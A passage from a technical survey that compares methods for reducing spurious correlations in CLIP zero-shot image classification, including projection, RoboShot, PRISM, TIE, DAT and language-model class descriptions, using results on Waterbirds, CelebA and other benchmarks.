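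Leaving out the class names lowers the result by 16.5 points on Waterbirds and by 29.4 on CelebA, where it falls far below that of unmodified CLIP. The drop suggests that CLIP does not represent gender as one fixed direction added to everything else. If it did, "male" minus "female" would give the same direction whether or not the sentence mentioned blond hair. The drop also suggests that a user needs new pairs for each new set of classes.

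The value of $\lambda$ matters much less. These are again ResNet-50 results, with average accuracy in brackets.

| $\lambda$ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 71.8% (80.8%) | 80.7% (83.9%) |
| 400 | 72.9% (79.5%) | 81.6% (84.2%) |
| 600 | 73.5% (79.2%) | 81.9% (84.3%) |
| 1,000 | 74.0% (78.7%) | 82.2% (84.4%) |

Multiplying $\lambda$ by five raises worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds falls by 2.1 points over the same range, so the method does worse on images outside the worst group, much as it did on the waterbird on water in the invented example. Chuang and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1{,}000$ after seeing that larger values helped the worst group, a comparison that requires group labels. But the scores vary too little with $\lambda$ for this choice to explain the large gains.

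### Do the gains hold up elsewhere?

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) ran the calibrated projection as a baseline for their own method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*. They say they used the spurious prompts from the original paper where these existed.

| Worst-group accuracy | Chuang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% to 74.0% | 35.4% to 64.8% |
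| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% to 68.8% | 31.9% to 58.6% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% to 82.2% | 69.7% to 69.1% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% to 76.1% | 73.4% to 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, the scores were lower than in the original, but the gains of 29.4 and 26.6 points were similar. A smaller model, ViT-B/32, gained 13.6 points. On CelebA, the improvement for ResNet-50 disappeared and ViT-B/32 lost a point.

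Lian and colleagues tested both versions on CelebA with ViT-L/14, grouping people by gender and age together. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses true cases or raises false alarms. It dropped from 54.0 to 49.3 with projection only and to 50.1 with calibration. The average difference in true positive rates between groups grew slightly, from 25.1 points to 26.0 and 26.1. Their other fairness measure, which looks at the worst class, improved from 45.0 points to 42.1 and 42.4. On FACET, a many-class set of full-body photographs, both versions lowered F1 by one to two points and made both fairness measures slightly worse. For social attributes, the method's benefits depend heavily on the measure and the dataset.

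The worst result comes from ISIC, a dataset of skin lesion photographs. The task is to separate benign from malignant lesions, and the spurious attribute is a coloured patch that often appears beside benign ones. Lu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, and found that the calibrated projection cut worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 21.4%, even though average accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.5%.

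Lu and colleagues blame editing only the text embeddings, which they say can misalign them with the images. But ISIC had no original prompts, and in such cases they generated prompts with tools like ChatGPT. A poor description of the patches could have done the same damage by skewing the direction of the projection, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### From word embeddings to backgrounds

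The projection comes from work on gender in language. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed using orthogonal projections to remove gender from word embeddings, and later researchers extended the idea to whole sentences. If the embedding of "doctor" leans towards "man", the method estimates a gender direction and subtracts the part of the "doctor" embedding that lies along it. Chuang and colleagues used the same projection but changed what $A$ describes. Its columns are vectors, so the formula is the same whether they come from sentences about men and women or about forests and oceans.

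Calibration has a precedent in the same work by Bolukbasi's group, who also took sets of words that differ only in gender and moved each set to its average, so that every other word would be equally far from all the words in the set. Chuang and colleagues keep the gendered prompts fixed and move the class prompt, because the classifier uses the class prompt's embedding.

Chuang and colleagues also applied the same algebra to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from CLIP text embeddings. The unmodified generator drew landbirds only on land, and after the correction it drew them on water as well. For gender, balancing the text embedding was not enough. The calibrated prompt for "a photo of a doctor" still produced skewed images, because the generator had learned its own bias from different training data. They had to shift the prompt towards "female", adjusting the shift after each batch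 of generated images. For five professions, this lowered the gender imbalance, measured by human labels, from 0.641 to 0.166, where 0.707 means that every image shows the same gender.

The reruns on CelebA show that success with backgrounds poorly predicts success with gender, even though the formula is the same for both. Chuang and colleagues also measured skew in searches of FairFace.

### What the prompts must name, and what text cannot repair

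The method needs no data, but the user has to suspect that the background matters, list its possible values in words, and write pairs for every class. Molahasani and colleagues point out that fixed prompts may not cover unanticipated biases. The Waterbirds prompts describe land and water, so they would do little about a shortcut based on lighting or the size of the bird. In the ISIC test, projecting out a known, easily named attribute still made the classifier worse, which could only be detected using images with group labels.

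Editing only the text is less of a restriction than it may seem. Because $P_0$ is symmetric and applying it twice changes nothing more, for an image embedding $x$

$$x\cdot P_0z=(P_0x)\cdot(P_0z)$$

Projecting the class texts therefore gives the same scores as projecting both the texts and the image. If a method applies the same $P_0$ to both, as one version of PRISM does with its own prompts, any difference in the predicted classes must come from the prompts or from how the embeddings are rescaled. This does not hold for every edit. Lian and colleagues deliberately leave some of the attribute in each embedding to protect accuracy, so editing both the texts and the images removes more of it than editing either alone. Their worst-class fairness measure on CelebA fell from 45.0 points to 41.1 when they edited only the texts, 41.7 when they edited only the images, and 40.1 when they edited both.

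Like an adapter, an edited text embedding cannot supply information that the image embedding lacks. Suppose the image encoder itself uses the background to infer the type of bird, and gives the waterbird on land the embedding (−0.6, 0.05, 0.80). Removing the exact background direction from the text embeddings leaves scores of 0.61 for waterbird and 0.68 for landbird. The image is still misclassified because the land has already reduced its bird coordinate from 0.4 to 0.05. Further changes to the text embeddings could correct this image, but they would apply to every other image too.

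Text descriptions may also point in a slightly different direction from the one along which real photographs vary, and images can help find that direction. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts CLIP's scores according to how typical an image is of each group, using a small reference set of images. With ViT-L/14, this method reaches 83.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.9% on CelebA, compared with 58.6% and 77.7% for the calibrated projection in Lu and colleagues' run. The paper calls the method zero-shot because it trains no parameters, but the Waterbirds reference set has 56 images from each group, including every waterbird on land in the training data. When the method used backgrounds inferred by CLIP instead of labels, ResNet-50 scored 63.7% on Waterbirds, about a point below what the calibrated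 projection achieved without any images.

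## Correcting the image embedding with spurious features named by a language model

Projecting a described feature out of the class prompts works only if the user can guess the shortcut. RoboShot, a method by Adila and colleagues, instead uses ChatGPT to list misleading and useful features for a task. CLIP's text encoder turns these answers into directions. The method then removes each image embedding's component along the misleading directions and increases its component along the useful ones. It requires no training and no images other than the one being classified. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rises from 27.3% to 45.2% on Waterbirds and from 74.3% to 82.6% on CelebA. With ALIGN, a similar model from Google, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 50.3% to 41.0%.

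### How RoboShot edits an embedding

Adila and colleagues prompt ChatGPT to list the "biased/spurious differences" between the classes, and then the "true visual differences". The answers come in pairs. "Water background" and "land background" are a harmful pair for the bird task, and "short beak" and "long beak" a helpful one. For a pair of phrases $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a text encoder $g$, the direction is

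$$v=\frac{g(s_1)-g(s_2)}{\lVert g(s_1)-g(s_2)\rVert}$$

With one harmful direction $v$ and one helpful direction $u$, RoboShot changes the image embedding $x$ in two steps:

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v,\qquad x\leftarrow x+\frac{x\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

The first step removes everything along $v$, and the second doubles whatever lies along $u$. The class prompts stay as they were.

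Adila and colleagues work through an example with an image of a landbird over water. The first coordinate of each embedding represents the background (positive for water), and the second represents the bird (positive for landbirds). The embeddings are (0.7, 0.3) for the image, (0.4, −0.6) for the waterbird prompt and (−0.4, 0.6) for the landbird prompt. The directions $v$ = (0.9, 0.1) and $u$ = (0.1, 0.9) are slightly wrong, as real ones would be.

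| | Image embedding | Waterbird score | Landbird score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| After removal | (−0.02, 0.22) | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| After boosting | (0.00, 0.43) | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Removal corrects the prediction, and boosting strengthens it. The result changes if the harmful direction contains more of the bird. With $v$ = (0.6, 0.4), removal leaves (0.08, −0.12), so the image looks slightly like a waterbird and the waterbird score stays at 0.10. Boosting then raises the score to 0.16, because it doubles the bird component even when that component points toward the wrong class.

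Both steps multiply the embedding by a fixed matrix, so RoboShot is still a linear classifier, like the text-side projection. Editing the class prompts could therefore give the same predictions. RoboShot adds the language model's list and the boosting step.

### When the edit should help

Adila and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which every embedding is a sum of $k$ perpendicular concepts. Each direction has a weight $\gamma$ on the concept it is meant to describe and random errors with variance $\sigma^2$ on all the others. Let $\alpha$ be the image's weight on a concept before the edit and $A$ its weight afterwards. If all $m$ directions have the same $\gamma$, their bound for a harmful concept simplifies to

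$$\left|\mathbb{E}[A]\right|\le|\alpha|\,(k+m-2)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}$$

and for a helpful concept they show that

$$\mathbb{E}[A]\ge\alpha\left(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+(k-1)\sigma^2}\right)$$

With perfect directions, the harmful weight drops to zero and the helpful one doubles. With imperfect directions, the first bound guarantees an average reduction in the harmful weight only if $\sigma^2/\gamma^2$ is below $1/(k+m-2)$. For 100 concepts and one direction of each kind, this requires the typical error on every other concept to be less than a tenth of the signal. The condition becomes stricter as the number of concepts grows, and nobody knows how many a real embedding contains. The paper's simulation worked well with errors of up to 10 or 20% of the signal, but it had only three concepts.

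The model also assumes that the errors are random and independent. If the text encoder always associates the phrase "water background" with waterbirds, the error is the same for every image and does not average out.

### Gains, losses and the ALIGN result

The table shows worst-group accuracy for the full method and for each step alone. AltCLIP is a version of CLIP with a different text encoder.

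| | Zero-shot | Removal only | Boosting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 27.9% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 27.3% | 35.8% | 29.8% | 45.2% |
| AltCLIP, Waterbirds | 35.8% | 59.0% | 35.2% | 54.8% |
| ALIGN, Waterbirds | 50.3% | 41.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% |
| ViT-B/32, CelebA | 72.7% | 81.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 74.3% | 82.8% | 73.1% | 82.6% |
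| AltCLIP, CelebA | 79.7% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 77.2% |
| ALIGN, CelebA | 77.2% | 78.0% | 81.4% | 83.4% |

For the two CLIP models, removing the spurious features accounts for most of the gain. On CelebA it accounts for the whole gain, and boosting alone slightly lowers worst-group accuracy.

On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, average accuracy falls from 88.7% to 79.9%. If these are plain averages over the 5,794 test images, the edited classifier makes about 510 more mistakes. Adila and colleagues found that removing the spurious features widens the correct class's lead over the incorrect one for birds on an unusual background, but narrows it for birds on their usual background. The usual background had been helping the classifier identify those birds. On CelebA, average accuracy instead rises from 80.6% to 85.5%.

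ALIGN's average accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 72.0% to 50.9%, about what guessing would give with two classes. Its gap still shrinks from 21.7 to 9.9 points, but this can happen with any classifier close to guessing. Adila and colleagues plotted the directions and found that the harmful and helpful ones are not distinguishable in ALIGN's text embedding space. The results for each step fit this explanation, since removal causes the drop in accuracy and boosting alone raises worst-group accuracy to 56.4%.

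The fall shows that naming the right feature is not enough, since water and land are the spurious backgrounds in Waterbirds whichever model classifies the images. RoboShot also assumes that the text encoder represents background and bird as separate directions, and that those directions match how images vary. ALIGN's text encoder does not seem to separate the two.

RoboShot also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, from 35.4% to 26.6% in a rerun by Lu and colleagues and from 41.0% to 27.6% in *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A later table by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues lists RoboShot's worst-group accuracy here as 69.6%, but that must be a copying error, because the gap printed beside it fits only 26.6%.

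RoboShot's performance also depends on the language model. Adila and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with three weaker models and tested ViT-B/32 on four datasets. They conclude that RoboShot still beats the zero-shot baseline, but its worst-group accuracy was lower than the baseline's in five of the twelve tests. Three of those five were on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where every weaker model reduced accuracy. All three improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but the best reached only 39.9%, compared with 54.4% for ChatGPT.

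Waterbirds is also an easy test of whether a language model can find a shortcut, because the benchmark dates from 2019 and ChatGPT may have been trained on descriptions of it. Adila and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 28.9% to 41.6%. The groups there are just the two diagnoses, so the result shows a better balance between classes but is little evidence about any shortcut.

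### Later methods that use no images from the task

Four later methods also leave CLIP's weights unchanged. SAGE selects among ready-made prompts. PRISM, by Molahasani and colleagues, learns a projection from written scene descriptions. TIE, by Lu and colleagues, shifts image embeddings, and Density-Aware Translation (DAT), by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, rescales similarity scores. An asterisk marks a version that infers the spurious attribute instead of receiving it as a label. Scores are worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 before and after applying each method.

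| Method | What it needs besides the class names | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | A list of generic prompt templates | 27.6% to 47.8% | 74.0% to 83.9% |
| RoboShot | Features listed by a language model | 27.3% to 45.2% | 74.3% to 82.6% |
| PRISM | Scenes written by a language model | 36.4% to 84.2% | 72.8% to 84.0% |
| TIE* | A named attribute and unlabelled task images | 31.9% to 61.6% | 73.4% to 82.0% |
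| TIE | The same, plus the true attribute of each test image | 31.9% to 78.8% | 73.4% to 84.6% |
| DAT* | A named attribute and task images with class labels | 31.9% to 79.8% | 73.4% to 84.9% |
| DAT | The same, plus attribute labels for those images | 31.9% to 83.3% | 73.4% to 84.9% |

SAGE needs less than the other methods. It scores each image with 80 general templates, such as "a photo of a [class]", and classifies the image with the template that has the largest difference between its highest and lowest class scores. If one template gives 0.27 for waterbird and 0.25 for landbird while another gives 0.24 and 0.29, SAGE uses the second and predicts "landbird".

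With two classes, this amounts to relying on the template whose class scores differ most. Ye and colleagues argue that a template affected by a shortcut produces nearly equal scores. Their theorem suggests the opposite, because the shortcut it describes makes the true class look very unlikely, which would produce a large difference in favour of the wrong class.

A control experiment replaces SAGE's selection rule with a random choice from the 80 templates. This raises ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 27.6% to 39.6%, so 12 points of SAGE's 20-point gain come from replacing the baseline prompt. For ResNet-50, a random template scores 45.8% and an average over all 80 scores 48.4%, both better than SAGE's 41.3%. The rule does better on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy over five models averages 75.3% for the baseline, 74.9% for a random template and 80.6% for SAGE.

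PRISM goes back to a language model. It first lists likely spurious attributes and then writes scene descriptions that combine every class with every attribute, for example a waterbird in a forest. PRISM uses the descriptions to train a matrix $P$. Write $s(y,a;\,y',a')$ for the similarity, after multiplication by $P$, between a description of class $y$ with attribute $a$ and one of class $y'$ with attribute $a'$. The loss is

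$$L=\underset{y,\;a\neq a'}{\text{mean}}\bigl[1-s(y,a;\,y,a')\bigr]+\underset{a,\;y\neq y'}{\text{mean}}\max\bigl(0,\;s(y,a;\,y',a)-m\bigr)$$

The first term pulls together waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The second pushes apart waterbirds and landbirds that share a background, until their similarity is below the margin $m$. PRISM then applies $P$ to both image and prompt embeddings. Like RoboShot, PRISM is still a linear classifier.

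PRISM scores 84.2% on Waterbirds, the best in the table, and also raises average accuracy from 89.3% to 93.6%. PRISM-mini, a simpler version that projects the listed attributes out directly, reaches 69.5%, which suggests that training on whole scenes adds about 15 points. On ResNet-50, the full method reaches 70.2%, up from 38.3%.

PRISM relies on text having the same shortcuts as images. Molahasani and colleagues tested this by running zero-shot classification on written bird scenes. Worst-group accuracy was 33.1% for text and 38.3% for images, which they take as evidence of similar bias. But the worst groups are different, and the group with 33.1% accuracy in text has 87.6% in images. The method's high final scores are better evidence for it than this comparison.

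The choice of language model affects PRISM even more than it affects RoboShot. On CelebA, PRISM scores 84.0% with GPT-4o, 81.6% with GPT-4o mini and 77.9% with o1. It scores 68.3% with DeepSeek R1 (8B) and 58.9% with Llama 3.2, both below the 72.8% of unmodified CLIP.

### Later methods that use images from the task

TIE starts from a text description of each value of the attribute, such as "a photo with a water background". Let $v_a$ be the scaled embedding of the description that fits the image, and $\lambda_a$ the average of $x\cdot v_a$ over images with that attribute. TIE replaces $x$ with

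$$x-\lambda_a v_a$$

The embeddings of all images with water move by the same amount, so they keep their positions relative to each other. A projection would remove their differences along $v_a$.

TIE lowers the score of each class prompt $c$ by $\lambda_a\,(v_a\cdot c)$, which depends on the image only through its background. Each background therefore has its own threshold for choosing between classes. Suppose $\lambda_a$ is 0.2 for water and the water description is 0.05 more similar to the waterbird prompt than to the landbird prompt. An image with water is then classified as a waterbird only if its original waterbird score exceeds its original landbird score by more than 0.01.

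TIE therefore needs the background label of every test image. TIE* infers the label by comparing the image with the background descriptions, and if the inferred background is wrong, so is the threshold. On Waterbirds, using inferred labels instead of true ones lowers the score by 17 points with ViT-L/14. With ResNet-50, TIE* scores 34.1%, slightly below unmodified CLIP. On CelebA, where the label is gender, which is easy to recognise, the drop is less than three points. Lu and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise the background from 1,000 labelled images, and with ViT-B/32 this worked nearly as well as using the true labels.

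Lu and colleagues argue that projection beats translation only when the spurious direction is almost perfect. Their formula for projection does not follow from their own definitions, but the corrected algebra supports a milder version of the claim. In their model, with every variance set to one and class prompts that weigh background and bird equally, an exact direction gives a worst-group accuracy of 84% for projection and 76% for translation. If the direction contains half as much bird as background, projection gets 67% and translation gets 71%. They also tried dozens of descriptions of land and water on real images, and TIE, which uses translation, did better than RoboShot, which uses projection.

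TIE* is still sensitive to wording. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, describing the background with a bare word gives 56.1%, and putting "A photo with a spurious feature" before the word raises this to 67.6%. When Ye and colleagues reran TIE* with ViT-L/14, they got 39.1% on Waterbirds instead of the original 61.6%, though their CelebA score of 83.5% was slightly higher than the original.

DAT compares each test image with a set of reference images from every group. For one group, let $d_k(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest reference image, and average over the $k$ nearest reference images $o$:

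$$D(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

$D$ is near 1 if the image lies among the group's examples and larger if it lies outside them. DAT then divides the image's similarity to a prompt for the whole group, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", by $D^{\lambda}$. It predicts the class with the highest corrected score, or it can average each class's scores and predict the class with the highest average.

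On Waterbirds, DAT sets the exponent $\lambda$ to 10, so the reference images probably affect the prediction more than the prompts do. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 to the prompt for landbirds on land and 0.25 to the one for waterbirds on land. If $D$ is just 0.8% larger for the landbird group, the waterbird group scores higher. DAT* uses $\lambda=1$ on Waterbirds, and both versions use $\lambda=1$ on CelebA, which gives the prompts more influence.

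Results on ALIGN support the idea that images can supply what text directions lack. On Waterbirds, DAT raises ALIGN's worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 73.4%. TIE raises it by about nine points from a slightly lower baseline, while SAGE lowers it by three.

### Which of these methods are zero-shot?

These papers all describe their methods as zero-shot or data-free. A zero-shot classifier uses no examples from the task, so the term does not fit DAT, which uses reference images labeled by class and background. DAT* infers the background labels but still sorts the reference images by their true class.

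DAT belongs with the methods that learn from labelled task data. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues reply that it trains no parameters, but a nearest-neighbour classifier also trains none and still depends entirely on labelled examples. DAT's 83.3% on Waterbirds is slightly below the contrastive adapter's 86.9%.

They are also right that others don't strictly follow the rule. TIE's public code calculates $\lambda_a$ from the task's training images. Those images need no class labels, so calling TIE* "zero-shot" is only slightly inaccurate. TIE itself receives the true background of each test image, which a user would rarely know. RoboShot has an optional "label-free adaptation" that learns a projection from unlabelled images but uses labelled validation images to choose the final version. With 100 validation images, ViT-B/32 gained three points on CelebA and lost one on Waterbirds.

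A named attribute is a milder requirement because it is text, like the class names, and involves no examples. But it identifies where the classifier fails, which is often the hardest thing to find out. RoboShot and PRISM get the attribute from a language model, so "zero-shot" describes them more accurately than it describes a method with a hand-written attribute, though it describes SAGE most accurately.

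Labels can still influence the choice of settings. Molahasani and colleagues compare margins, numbers of descriptions and language models by worst-group accuracy, which requires labelled images, and they use a learning rate ten times higher on Waterbirds than on CelebA. A user without labels could reasonably have chosen o1 for PRISM and lost six points on CelebA, or chosen Llama 3.2 and done worse than unmodified CLIP. That user could also apply RoboShot to ALIGN and be unable to tell that the bird classifier was now performing close to chance.

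## Class descriptions written by a language model

RoboShot uses a language model to name the features it removes or strengthens in an image embedding. A simpler option is to put the language model's words directly into the class prompts. *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2022) proposed this to make CLIP more accurate and to explain its answers. It describes a tiger by its stripes and claws, and if the phrase about stripes scores highest, it treats the stripes as the reason for the answer. However, random characters raise average accuracy about as much as the descriptions do, which casts doubt on whether users could steer CLIP away from backgrounds by describing the animal.

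### Scoring a class by its descriptions

Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which features help to distinguish each class in a photo. They turned each item in its answer into a phrase that starts with the class name, such as "waffle, which has a grid pattern". Let $D(c)$ be the set of phrases for class $c$, and let $\hat f(x)$ and $\hat g(d)$ be the embeddings of image $x$ and phrase $d$, scaled to length one. The score for the class is

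$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\hat f(x)\cdot\hat g(d)$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Because the score is an average, an image can still match its class if one of the features is hidden.

Adding class descriptions written by a language model raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on ImageNet from 58.5% to 63.0%. But the 58.5% baseline used only the class name as the prompt, which is a weak baseline. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) added "A photo of a" to the prompts both with and without descriptions, and the descriptions then raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 63.1%. About three quarters of the original gain therefore came from the choice of baseline.

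Menon and Vondrick contrast their method with prompt ensembling, which averages the embeddings of several templates and which they consider harder to interpret. The two are nearly the same calculation, since

$$\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d}\hat f(x)\cdot\hat g(d)=\hat f(x)\cdot\left[\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d}\hat g(d)\right]$$

The right-hand side is a linear classifier with one weight vector per class. It differs from ensembling only in that ensembling usually rescales that vector to length one. The score splits into a part for each phrase, but this does not show that stripes in the image produced the part for stripes. Every phrase contains the word "tiger", so an image whose CLIP embedding is close to that of "tiger" will tend to score well on all of them.

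Some phrases matched the wrong thing. "Jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" retrieved stock photos of jaguars, probably because of the word "stock". For Vespa scooters, GPT-3 described a wasp, which is what "vespa" means in Italian.

Menon and Vondrick also edited descriptions to correct a bias. GPT-3 had described weddings with a groom in a tuxedo, and CLIP did poorly on weddings from other cultures. Menon and Vondrick wrote more sets of wedding descriptions, with clothes such as a dashiki or a kimono, and chose "wedding" whenever any of these sets or the original had the highest score. Accuracy on weddings from the other cultures rose substantially. But each added set gives "wedding" another way to get the highest score on any image, so some of the improvement could come from answering "wedding" more often.

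### Random words do as well

Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". Their method, WaffleCLIP, averages over 30 of these strings per class and needs no language model. In a separate experiment, they kept GPT-3's descriptions but drew a few at random and gave the same ones to every class, so the descriptions for both waffle and hamburger might include "webbed feet". The table shows average accuracy for ViT-B/32.

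| | Plain CLIP | GPT-3 descriptions | Random words and characters | Same descriptions for every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.01% | 63.12% | 63.31% | 62.89% |
| ImageNetV2 (newer test images) | 54.71% | 55.82% | 55.92% | 55.47% |
| CUB (birds) | 51.28% | 52.47% | 52.38% | 52.64% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.78% | 43.29% | 44.31% | 39.74% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 39.12% | 40.47% | 40.56% | 40.29% |
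| Food101 | 82.59% | 82.79% | 83.25% | 83.82% |
| Oxford Pets | 85.06% | 86.54% | 85.70% | 87.04% |
| Describable Textures | 43.18% | 43.99% | 43.16% | 43.35% |
| Average | 57.34% | 58.56% | 58.57% | 58.16% |

On average, random text performs almost exactly as well as the descriptions. EuroSAT affects these averages disproportionately, and its results vary a lot between random draws. Without EuroSAT, the descriptions gain 1.04 points over plain CLIP, random text gains 0.90, and shared descriptions gain 1.08. The real descriptions do slightly better on the other two models that Roth and colleagues tested, by 0.2 points on ViT-L/14 and 0.6 on ResNet-50.

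A simple model shows why text that is the same for every class can help. Suppose that the embedding of "class $c$, which has $d$" is a sum

$$a_c+b_d+e_{cd}$$

where $a_c$ depends on the class, $b_d$ on the description, and $e_{cd}$ is an error specific to that wording. If every class has the same descriptions, the average of the $b_d$ terms adds the same amount to every class score and cannot change the answer. Averaging does shrink the errors, which leaves a better estimate of $a_c$. If the classes have different descriptions, the $b_d$ terms no longer cancel, so they can help or do harm.

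Other experiments by Roth and colleagues fit this model. When they gave each class its own random selection of GPT-3's descriptions, accuracy averaged 56.8%, below plain CLIP. With five times as many descriptions per class, it recovered to 58.0%, as one would expect if the differences between the lists averaged out. Adding random noise directly to the class embeddings never helped, which also makes sense because noise centred on an embedding averages back to the same embedding, while different wordings can average to a better one.

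Roth and colleagues also scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the mean. Average accuracy over eleven datasets was 54.7%, compared with 56.1% for the mean and 55.0% for plain CLIP. They conclude that CLIP cannot use the additional meaning in the descriptions. This result is weaker evidence than the one from random strings, because one accidental match can easily distort the maximum of several noisy scores, and classes with more descriptions have more chances of such a match. Taking the best description could therefore lower accuracy even if most descriptions were informative.

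### What the descriptions still contribute

Averaging explains most of the gain in accuracy, but CLIP must also respond to the descriptions' content to some extent, because wrong descriptions lower accuracy. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists of descriptions between classes, average accuracy fell to 55.0%, more than two points below plain CLIP. On birds and pets, however, the swap made almost no difference.

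The best evidence that descriptions can help comes from classes that became famous after CLIP was trained. Menon and Vondrick added a few images of the word game Wordle and of the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, to 50,000 ImageNet images. A search with GPT-3's descriptions found all of the added images, while a search with the class name alone found no Wordle images and only one of the ship. The test is very small, but random strings would have been very unlikely to identify Wordle.

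Roth and colleagues also found that descriptions change more of CLIP's individual answers than random text does, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. They call descriptions and random text complementary, and report that adding descriptions to WaffleCLIP raises average accuracy from 58.6% to 60.2%. But the prompts behind that result also name a broad category, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle". WaffleCLIP with broad categories and no descriptions scores 59.5%, so the descriptions add only about 0.7 points, most of which comes from EuroSAT.

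The broad categories raise plain CLIP's accuracy from 57.3% to 59.0%, more than the descriptions do. GPT-3 picks the category after seeing the list of class names, so the category can clarify whether "boxer" means a dog or an athlete. On pets, the correct category ("breed") scores 86.7%, while incorrect ones score between 79.9% and 83.7%, below the plain prompt. On EuroSAT, though, the category's meaning explains little of the improvement. Calling the satellite images "land use" raises accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%, but calling them "food" raises it to 47.8%.

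These experiments measure average accuracy but not worst-group accuracy, and a description can raise the average by making the classifier rely more on a shortcut.

### Descriptions that name a shortcut

A language model asked what a mountain bike looks like may list trees and a road along with the wheels and handlebars. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) checked the attributes used by two methods that train CLIP on a few labelled images per class. ArGue gets its attributes from a language model, and CPL picks them from a fixed vocabulary. About 6% of each method's attributes described something that often accompanies the object but is not part of it.

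Tian and colleagues removed the spurious attributes by hand and trained again. On classes left out of training, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.7% for ArGue and from 65.3% to 67.7% for CPL. Asking the language model to focus on the object itself helped much less, lowering the share of spurious attributes from 6.1% to 5.8% and raising accuracy by 0.3 points.

In zero-shot classification, by contrast, removing the spurious descriptions lowered accuracy. Over seven datasets, Menon and Vondrick's method averaged 66.6% with all its descriptions and 65.8% without the spurious ones, while plain CLIP averaged 65.4%. The spurious descriptions therefore accounted for roughly two thirds of the gain. This is probably because the test images have the same correlations as the web, so a phrase about trees helps to find mountain bikes. To be sure, one would also have to remove the same number of ordinary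 descriptions and check whether accuracy falls by less.

Tian and colleagues then looked for test images that lack the spurious attributes, such as aircraft without sky. PromptSRC, a method that learns its prompts from labelled images, scored 39.7% on the full aircraft test set and 21.4% on this subset. On ImageNet, it scored 72.5% and 63.1%.

To reduce the drop, they generated images of the spurious attributes alone and trained the model to distinguish these from the real class, such as a streetlight from a vehicle. This raised accuracy by 5.5 points on the ImageNet subset and by 1.4 points on the full test set. In a test on left-out classes, adding generated images of the attributes raised average accuracy from 72.9% to 76.4%, while adding the same number of generated images of the classes themselves raised it only to 73.5%, so extra data alone does not explain the benefit.

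### Naming the background in the prompt

A prompt can name the background instead of leaving it out. Zhang and Ré wrote one prompt for each of the four groups, such as "a waterbird on a land background", and classified each image by its best-matching prompt. This would remove the shortcut if each score were the sum of a bird term and a background term, an assumption Project-Probe-Aggregate also makes.

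The results are inconsistent. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 36.6% to 55.9%, but naming gender on CelebA lowered it from 74.0% to 70.8%. With ViT-L/14, it rose by less than two points on Waterbirds and by ten on CelebA. Adila and colleagues tested the same approach as a baseline for RoboShot. On Waterbirds, they found that accuracy rose from 27.9% to 43.5% with ViT-B/32 but fell from 27.3% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14. The two papers report opposite effects for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, although their starting accuracies are less than two points apart. Differences in wording could be responsible.

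Group prompts work much better on Living-17, where they name the kind of animal, such as "gibbon" instead of "ape". They raised ViT-L/14's score from 4.0% to 48.0%. Zhu and colleagues list the same 48.0% as this model's ordinary zero-shot score, so they may have copied the wrong row.

### PerceptionCLIP: infer the context, then the class

An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, also name the context in the prompt, but first estimate which context fits the image. Let $s(y,z)$ be the image's similarity to a prompt for class $y$ in context $z$, such as "a photo of a landbird, on water". The method estimates the probability of each context as

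$$\hat p(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_y e^{s(y,z)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'}\sum_y e^{s(y,z')/\tau}}$$

It then calculates the probability of each class within each context and averages over the contexts:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z \hat p(z\mid x)\,\frac{e^{s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(y',z)}}$$

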